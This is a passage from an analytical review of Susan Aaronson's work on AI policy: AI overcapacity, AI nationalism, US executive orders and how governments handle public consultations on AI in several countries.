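Her comparison begins in the 19th century, when governments decided that steel was essential to growth and national security and protected their own producers. By the 1950s, she writes, the world had too much steel, and manufacturers were replacing it with plastics and aluminium. Governments in Japan, India, the United States and Europe kept their capacity anyway, because they needed steel for construction and weapons. In 2023 the OECD still predicted that the surplus would grow.

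Aaronson thinks governments now see AI in the same way. More than 60 countries were spending public money to create, spread or study it, according to a 2023 review of programs reported to the OECD. The EU had provided about $1 billion a year since 2018, and Saudi Arabia planned to invest some $40 billion from its sovereign wealth fund at home and abroad. She considered each of these investments understandable but foresaw four harms if together they produced a surplus:

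- Countries might dump their excess AI abroad, making it easier for criminals to acquire.
- Firms or governments competing for capital might drop guardrails, the measures that limit AI's harmful effects.
- Governments might hoard data or restrict access to technology, which would hinder cooperation on wicked problems such as climate change.
- Investment in AI might come at the expense of other technologies and other ways of analyzing data.

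An invented example shows how sensible national decisions could add up to a surplus. Suppose five countries each use 20 units of AI computing a year, so world demand is 100 units. Each government subsidizes data centres that can supply 30 units, 20 for its own needs and 10 for export. Capacity is now 150 units, and all five countries are trying to export to one another. Suppose a unit costs $10 to supply, $7 for chips and buildings and $3 for electricity and staff. Once the centres exist, an owner with idle machines gains by selling at any price above $3, so the price falls well below $10.

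A private owner would then stop replacing old chips, and the surplus would shrink. But a government that considers its data centres vital to national security may cover the losses, and if all five governments do so, the surplus will last. This is what Aaronson means by governments intervening to "create and sustain capacity".

### Does the comparison hold?

The op-ed wrongly describes demand for steel as continuing to shrink. World steel production was about ten times as high in 2023 as in 1950. There is too much capacity because governments and companies added mills even faster than demand rose. This correction helps Aaronson in one respect, because investors can likewise build too much AI capacity even if the use of AI grows rapidly.

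AI also differs from steel in that a developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost, while each tonne of steel takes ore and energy to make. Some developers already give away open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Criminals can therefore get capable AI without any surplus or dumping, so the first of her four harms doesn't depend on overcapacity. A steel mill can operate for decades, but large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years. A surplus of AI chips should therefore disappear sooner than surplus steel capacity, unless someone keeps paying to replace the chips.

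Governments are also smaller players in AI than the op-ed implies. The number of countries with AI programs is a poor measure of supply, because a program may be a research grant or a training course. Private companies invest far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other capital projects, many times what Saudi Arabia planned to invest in total. These companies may be building too much, but they answer to shareholders and will cut back if returns disappoint. The steel comparison would fit them better if governments began to rescue failing data centres.

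AI data centres are currently buying so many memory chips that manufacturers cannot meet demand from everyone else. The shortage could still be followed by a surplus of computing power, because companies are ordering based on forecasts that may be wrong.

A surplus of AI services is also different from a surplus of computing power, which would leave data centres idle. Too many similar chatbots could be competing for the same customers while every chip was busy. A country can have surplus computing power even during a global shortage. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that China had built hundreds of AI data centres with local governments' encouragement and that many stood unused. Chinese media estimated that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was idle. Some of it was in the wrong place or unsuited to customers' needs. This is the closest case so far to what Aaronson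 described, because officials were pursuing a national priority rather than responding to customers.

The memory shortage is evidence for her fourth harm, which doesn't require a surplus. Phone makers now pay more for memory, so people who rely on cheap phones are already bearing some of the cost of investment in AI. Her third harm is more plausible in a shortage than in a surplus, since a government with more computing power than it can use has good reason to sell it.

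Aaronson urged governments to discuss overcapacity at the G7, the G20 and the UN. The G20 had tried this with steel, setting up a Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity in 2016. China, which makes more than half of the world's steel, left three years later, and the surplus remains. A similar forum for AI could at least collect figures on public spending. But governments that regard AI as vital to their security would be even less willing to accept limits on it than on steel.

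### AI sovereignty and AI nationalism

The op-ed barely covers how governments hold back one another's AI industries, which is the subject of Aaronson's September 2024 CIGI paper, *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*. The paper distinguishes AI sovereignty from AI nationalism. AI sovereignty is the aim of developing AI within a nation's borders, by and for its own people. AI nationalism means policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, whether or not officials intend this. The phrase "AI nationalism" comes from Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur who predicted an AI arms race in 2018 and later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute.

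The paper concentrates on data and computing infrastructure. These are its main examples:

| Policy | Where | Purpose | Position under trade rules, in Aaronson's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips | United States, Japan, some EU countries | Slow down China | Allowed under the national security exception |
| Subsidized computing | China, EU, United States | Help domestic developers | Other countries may be able to challenge it |
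| Shared pools of data | EU | Help domestic developers | Unclear |
| Requirements to store data locally | El Salvador, Russia, Vietnam | Not mainly about AI | Unclear |
| Privacy laws | China, EU, Russia | Protect personal data | Allowed under privacy exceptions |
| Disclosure of data provenance | EU | Make AI more trustworthy | Might breach the duty to treat similar products alike |

The last two rows show that the definition is too broad. Aaronson had asked Congress for a privacy law and wanted developers to disclose where their data came from, yet both policies appear in her table of AI nationalism. She says they are not meant to discriminate, but if intent doesn't matter, almost any national rule that costs a foreign company more than a domestic one counts as nationalist. It would be more useful to ask whether a government could achieve the same purpose with less harm to foreigners, which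 is close to the test trade law already applies.

She argues that the clearer examples backfire. After the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, China stepped up its own measures. A directive that year required state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027, and 17 Chinese cities later promised vouchers to help AI start-ups rent computing power. China had announced its drive for technological leadership in 2015, so the controls probably accelerated this policy rather than caused it. Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models but remain some months behind the leading American ones. Supporters of the controls can credit them for this gap, although critics can point out that it is small.

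Aaronson also argues that protected companies may become "lazy", though she acknowledges that the research is divided. Some economists found that competition from Chinese imports made European firms more innovative, while others found that it made American firms less so. Her evidence on concentration is stronger. The US Federal Trade Commission counted only about 20 firms with the computing power, capital and data to develop large language models. Policies that favour these firms leave other countries more dependent on them, a risk that government reports in Australia and the Netherlands had already identified.

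She concludes that "AI internationalism is in everyone's interest". Smaller countries have a less demanding option, which an article in Lawfare calls weak AI sovereignty. Trusted allies can control some of the inputs a country needs (data, computing power, talent and energy), whereas strong sovereignty means getting them all from domestic sources. Weak sovereignty costs far less, but it works only as long as the allies remain reliable.

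Aaronson developed the argument in a 2025 article in the Journal of World Trade. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* asks whether some countries are reviving policies that enrich them at others' expense. In a shorter piece that year, "China-U.S. Rivalry Will Split the World into Competing AI Camps", she credited competition between the two countries with technological breakthroughs and lower costs, according to a summary on her research group's website. But she warned that it might also divide the world into separate realms of AI products and governance.

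### The WTO's view of AI, and AI in factories

The WTO published its first major report on AI and trade in November 2024 and thanked Aaronson, among others, for comments on an early draft. A second followed in September 2025. According to *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025), the second report found that AI could speed up growth and expand trade, but that governments' choices would decide how widely people shared the benefits.

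In a December 2025 response, Aaronson called the WTO's assessment "thoughtful but incomplete". According to the summary in the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *AI and Trade* (2025), she recommended that the WTO work with civil society groups that understand competition policy and data governance, and that it research global issues related to trade. She also wanted it to use trade policy reviews, its regular examinations of each member's policies, to learn more about global data markets. This last proposal is practical because the reviews already exist and need no new treaty. The reviews could also collect the figures on AI subsidies that her overcapacity argument lacks. But a review ends in a discussion and doesn't require the member to change anything.

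In early 2026 Aaronson applied the idea of overcapacity to physical goods in "AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made." She wrote it for CIGI with Michael Moreno, her co-author on the chatbot studies, and TRAILS also posted it. China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea are all promoting AI in factories. Such factories are expensive, so their owners may keep producing to recover the cost even when demand is weak, and sell the surplus cheaply abroad.

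Overcapacity is easier to imagine in manufactured goods than in AI itself, since each car or solar panel costs money to make and needs a buyer. But Aaronson and Moreno also say that AI will help firms respond directly to changes in demand, which should reduce overproduction. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of a factory's cost its owner has already paid and whether a government will cover its losses. China already had a surplus of several goods before AI was common in its factories, so subsidies may matter more than the technology.

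Aaronson and Moreno expect only large companies to be able to afford the investment. These companies could also earn more by selling services with their goods, as Boeing does when it uses AI to monitor the condition of aircraft it has sold. They think China is best placed to keep producing, because it offers firms patient capital and locates research labs close to factories. They cite 295,000 industrial robots "operating with limited human supervision" as evidence of its lead. That figure is too low. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed that many in 2024 alone and had about two million in use.

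Aaronson and Moreno also warn that workers may turn against governments that seem to favour machines. They want China and the United States to cooperate before this happens, but they acknowledge that governments have failed for more than 50 years to agree on reducing excess capacity in major industries.

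## US executive action and the public's say, late 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government, and it told agencies to write standards and guidance for many uses of AI. Parts of the order bound companies, unlike the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was voluntary. But the next president could cancel the order, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement. *The Real AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, quotes it as declaring the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order told officials to undo any measures from Biden's order that hindered this aim and to write an action plan.

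Aaronson commented on Biden's order in *Trump 2.0: Clash of the tech bros* (2024), which Fortune published three weeks after Trump won the election. She credited Biden with many steps to secure American leadership in AI and thought some technology executives valued the clarity his orders had given them. But she had doubts about the order's central aim, trustworthy AI, which she called "an ill-defined concept" in *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025).

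### "Trump 2.0: Clash of the tech bros"

Aaronson wrote in the Fortune op-ed that Trump had no interest in technology in 2016. Tech leaders wanted open markets, skilled immigrants and free data flows, and he spent much of his first term in disputes with companies such as Facebook and Amazon. Fear of Chinese competitors brought them closer, and many in the industry quietly welcomed his efforts to keep AI components from China. Biden expanded those efforts but also challenged the market power of the largest companies, and a significant number of executives and investors backed Trump in 2024. Aaronson expected this alliance to be unstable because the companies courting Trump wanted different things.

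She listed seven things the new administration might do, and for most of them she said where the companies would disagree:

| What Trump might do | Division she expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End efforts to advance trustworthy AI | Elon Musk against executives who liked Biden's orders | Trump revoked Biden's main AI order |
| Maintain international work on AI safety | Musk feared extinction, others feared discrimination and errors | The US refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025, but its AI Safety Institute survived under a new name |
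| Stop challenging the data giants | None | The government cleared Google's purchase of the security firm Wiz but continued antitrust cases against Google, Meta and Amazon |
| Further restrict adversaries' access to US data | Disagreement over the effects | New restrictions took effect in April 2025, though Biden's officials had written them |
| Renew digital trade agreements | Little | The US sought data commitments in bilateral deals |
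| Rethink support for open AI models | OpenAI and other closed developers against open ones | The July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open models |
| Divide the industry over AI sovereignty | Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon against companies that saw protectionism | The Action Plan promoted exports of American AI |

Aaronson's clearest misjudgment was about open models. She thought OpenAI might challenge the government's support for them, but the company released open-weight models of its own in August 2025. She also simplified Musk's position when she described him as determined to limit AI regulation. Three months earlier he had publicly supported a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models.

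The companies disagreed over chip exports, with Nvidia lobbying against tight controls and Anthropic lobbying for them. In May 2025, according to Foreign Affairs, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks justified selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as necessary "to win the AI race". The Action Plan took the same approach two months later. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* describes the plan as seeking dominance through innovation, lighter regulation and foreign sales, and a Chinese plan released three days later as emphasizing collaboration. These two plans prompted Aaronson's warning that the world might split into competing AI camps.

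The executives at first stood together in public. Nusca (2025) reported in *What the Trump presidency means for the tech industry (so far)* that Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Musk all attended Trump's inauguration. Aaronson opened a later piece, "Regrets of the Tech Bros", with that scene, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub.

Aaronson was right that the alliance would be quarrelsome, but she did not forecast the worst quarrels. She looked for the causes in technology policy and missed the hostility between the executives and the rest of Trump's coalition. Her op-ed doesn't mention Trump's populist supporters, who were attacking Musk over visas for skilled workers within about a month of its publication. In April 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quoted Steve Bannon, a White House official in Trump's first term, calling tech executives "narcissistic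 globalists". Musk broke with Trump that June over a spending bill that had little to do with AI.

### Pooling federal data

On 20 March 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified data with one another to fight fraud and waste. News outlets reported that the White House had chosen Palantir, a data analytics company, to build a "master database", which Palantir denied. In *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, Aaronson and Moreno argued that the United States was copying a mistake China had made with its social credit system. Under that system, announced in 2014, agencies would share data on citizens and companies and use it to rate them and influence their behaviour. They blamed the system for corruption and distrust.

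Aaronson and Moreno thought a single federal data set would be easier to steal from than many separate ones, and that officials could use it to profile Americans and target people out of favour with the administration. People who feared this might lie to the government or stop answering, which would make federal data less accurate and representative. Aaronson and Moreno asked Congress to forbid a unified data set and to ban agencies from using personal data to track people or discriminate against them. They also wanted quarterly reports on how the government uses AI to analyze such data, and a narrower exception in the Privacy Act of 1974 for disclosing personal information for "routine" uses.

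The op-ed treats sharing data and building a single database as the same thing. An agency can check a list of pensioners against another agency's death records without merging the two, which carries a much lower risk of theft. Some sharing is also worthwhile because fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, according to a 2024 estimate by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The comparison with China is also loose, since China has never given every citizen a single national score.

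Aaronson's own wicked problems agency would also pool personal data, but only if the holders chose to take part and anonymized the data first. Her earlier work would fit better with strict limits on what data agencies may combine, and for what purpose, than with a complete ban.

### Programs without evaluations

Aaronson also complains that governments announce AI programs without checking whether they work, and ask for the public's views without responding to them. This criticism applies to Biden's administration as much as to Trump's. She thinks both habits undermine public trust in AI and in the officials who govern it.

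In *Building Trust in AI*, Aaronson (2023) found that governments had evaluated fewer than one percent of their AI programs. She and a research assistant classified 814 programs that 61 countries and the EU had reported to the OECD by August 2022. Four were duplicates and 30 were blank, which left 780. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of these, but she found only four evaluations and three more in progress. Of the other 41 claims, 27 had no link to an evaluation, eight linked to ordinary reports, five had links that failed or led to pages without the evaluation, and one linked to a document she could not translate.

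Four is therefore a minimum, because the untranslated document was a Japanese evaluation and others may exist without a working link. The total of 814 also includes advisory bodies, statements of principle and published reports, which governments would not normally evaluate as they would a grant program. The OECD told Aaronson that most initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to judge them. She replied that some programs had started decades ago. Her strongest finding, that governments said they had evaluated 48 programs but could show the results for very few, doesn't depend on the total.

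### How she judges whether a government listened

Aaronson developed her method for studying consultations with Adam Zable, a researcher at her university. In 2023, Aaronson and Zable (2023), in *Missing Persons*, examined whether governments had informed and consulted citizens when they wrote national AI strategies. Aaronson and Zable drew on data about 68 countries and the EU. They asked five questions about each consultation:

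- How and when did the government engage with its citizens?
- What materials did it give them?
- Did it try to reach a broad cross-section of the public?
- Who took part?
- Did it provide evidence that it had used the feedback?

They then placed each government on a scale from the International Association for Public Participation, which runs from informing people, through consulting, involving and collaborating with them, to letting them decide. The last question is the most relevant to whether anyone listened. To answer it, Aaronson looks in reports and speeches for an account of what people said and how it affected the decision. This method can show whether a government explained itself, but not what officials read or discussed in private.

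### The US consultation on open models

Biden's order had told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, to ask the public about open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Supporters say this helps small companies and researchers, while critics fear it also helps criminals. NTIA accepted comments from 20 February to 27 March 2024 and published its report that July.

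NTIA counted 332 written comments. Aaronson counted 326 after removing duplicates and sorted them by how the commenters described themselves. Individuals sent 241, or 74 percent, 81 of them anonymously. Firms sent 30, research institutions 25, non-profits 17, trade associations nine and others four. NTIA had asked 52 questions, and most people answered only one or two.

Aaronson found little sign of outreach beyond an official notice and speeches at two Washington think tanks, one given six days before the deadline. She wrote that NTIA's report barely mentioned the comments and gave no details of them. When she asked to interview the staff, NTIA arranged a discussion and then cancelled it. She conceded that the agency might have done more outreach than she could find, and that she could not tell whether 326 comments was a lot or a few. For comparison, the Trump White House received more than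 10,000 comments when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025.

Aaronson's evidence shows only that NTIA failed to explain how it used the comments, which is a lesser fault than ignoring them, so "talking to a brick wall" is too harsh a description. She reports that most commenters supported open models, and NTIA recommended that the government not restrict them for now, according to Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*. In March 2024 the head of NTIA, Alan Davidson, said the agency had already learned to compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and existing information. The final report made that comparison, according to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had urged flexible regulation in its comments and welcomed the report for recommending it. Still, the comments may not have changed anyone's mind, since Davidson had once worked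 for Mozilla, which has long supported open software.

### Whom should an agency listen to?

Aaronson cites a 2023 poll in which YouGov, a polling company, explained the arguments for and against open models to 1,128 people and asked whether developers should open-source powerful ones. 23 percent said yes, 47 percent said no and 30 percent did not know. An agency that followed the comments would have gone against most respondents with an opinion, which makes it harder to say what listening to the public would have meant.

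Aaronson accepts that the commenters were unrepresentative, and she blames NTIA for not reaching more people. But wider publicity would not make comments representative, because people would still choose whether to respond. Some alternatives she describes address this problem. France, the EU and Taiwan have invited randomly chosen citizens to discuss AI, and Meta and Stanford University recruited nearly 6,000 people in 32 countries for a weekend of deliberation about online bullying. Participants hear from and question experts before giving their views. The disadvantages are cost and scale. An American assembly on AI in 2023 paid just 40 people to take part.

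Organized groups can also dominate a consultation, and Aaronson wrote that NTIA mostly heard from people who already had a voice in AI policy. That is hard to reconcile with her own count, in which three-quarters of the comments came from individuals, a third of them anonymous. But a company that pays lawyers to answer all 52 questions will probably influence a report more than someone who sends in a tweet, as one commenter did.

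A large number of comments can also be misleading. When the Federal Communications Commission asked about internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Chatbots make this kind of fraud easier, though Aaronson and Moreno also suggest using them to help people understand technical consultations.

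An agency may also consider a view carefully and reject it. US law already requires agencies to answer significant comments when they write binding regulations, and a court can overturn a regulation if they don't. NTIA was writing an advisory report, so this duty did not apply. Extending that duty to major consultations on AI would address much of Aaronson's complaint without requiring officials to agree with commenters.

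### Australia and Colombia

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno 2025) compared the NTIA consultation with two others. CIGI published the study in December 2025 as "Public Concerns About AI Are Getting Lost in Translation".

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Open-weight models |
| Time to comment | 9 weeks in 2023 | 9 days in 2024 | 5 weeks in 2024 |
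| Written responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published responses | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 74% |
| Outreach | 11 roundtables and an online town hall | Website and social media posts | Official notice and speeches |
| Reply to the public | Detailed interim response | Brief statement that comments had improved the roadmap | No summary of comments, according to Aaronson |

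Aaronson and Moreno stress that less than one percent of each population took part. That share is a poor benchmark, because one percent of Americans is more than three million people, and no agency could read that many comments carefully. It matters more who responds and what officials do with the answers.

Colombia is Aaronson and Moreno's best example. Its science ministry did not attach the draft roadmap to its call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry published the final version six days after the comment deadline, with the same structure and, as far as they could see, no marked changes. It told them by email that its staff had carefully analyzed the comments and used relevant ones to refine the document. The ministry had consulted academics and industry beforehand, so it may have already considered the main arguments, but six days left little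 time to consider new ones.

Australia did much better. During its consultation, the final report came out on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully demanded welfare repayments based on automated calculations. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have encouraged people to respond. In January 2024 the government published an account of what it had heard and what it would do. It set up a temporary expert group to advise on rules for AI, and Aaronson and Moreno describe this as a response to the submissions.

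They still gave Australia the same rating as the other two countries, arguing that none of the three "really took the comments they received and changed policies". This is a stricter test than the one they recommend to officials, who "should show how they responded". Australia passed the second test, but the rating doesn't reflect this, so it gives other governments little reason to follow Australia's example. The government's decision in December 2025 to drop its plan for mandatory AI rules does support some of their scepticism.

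Aaronson and Moreno also propose using AI to help large groups deliberate. They cite a study in which more than 80 percent of participants felt "more heard" when software organized their discussion than in an ordinary chat room. But people can feel heard without influencing a decision, and better software would not make officials respond. According to OECD figures they cite, only 32 percent of people in member countries think their government would likely adopt views from a public consultation.

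In May 2026, Aaronson and Moreno applied the comparison to Canada in *Meaningful Engagement*. Canada's government had said it wanted to hear from a wide range of Canadians about AI. Aaronson and Moreno recommended teaching citizens more about AI, enlisting civil society groups to publicize consultations, and opening a permanent website for questions and feedback. They also wanted an ombudsperson in every government department to investigate and resolve complaints about AI. The ombudsperson is the most useful of the four proposals because it makes a named official responsible for replying. It would work best if that official could make a department publish its reasons for rejecting public requests.
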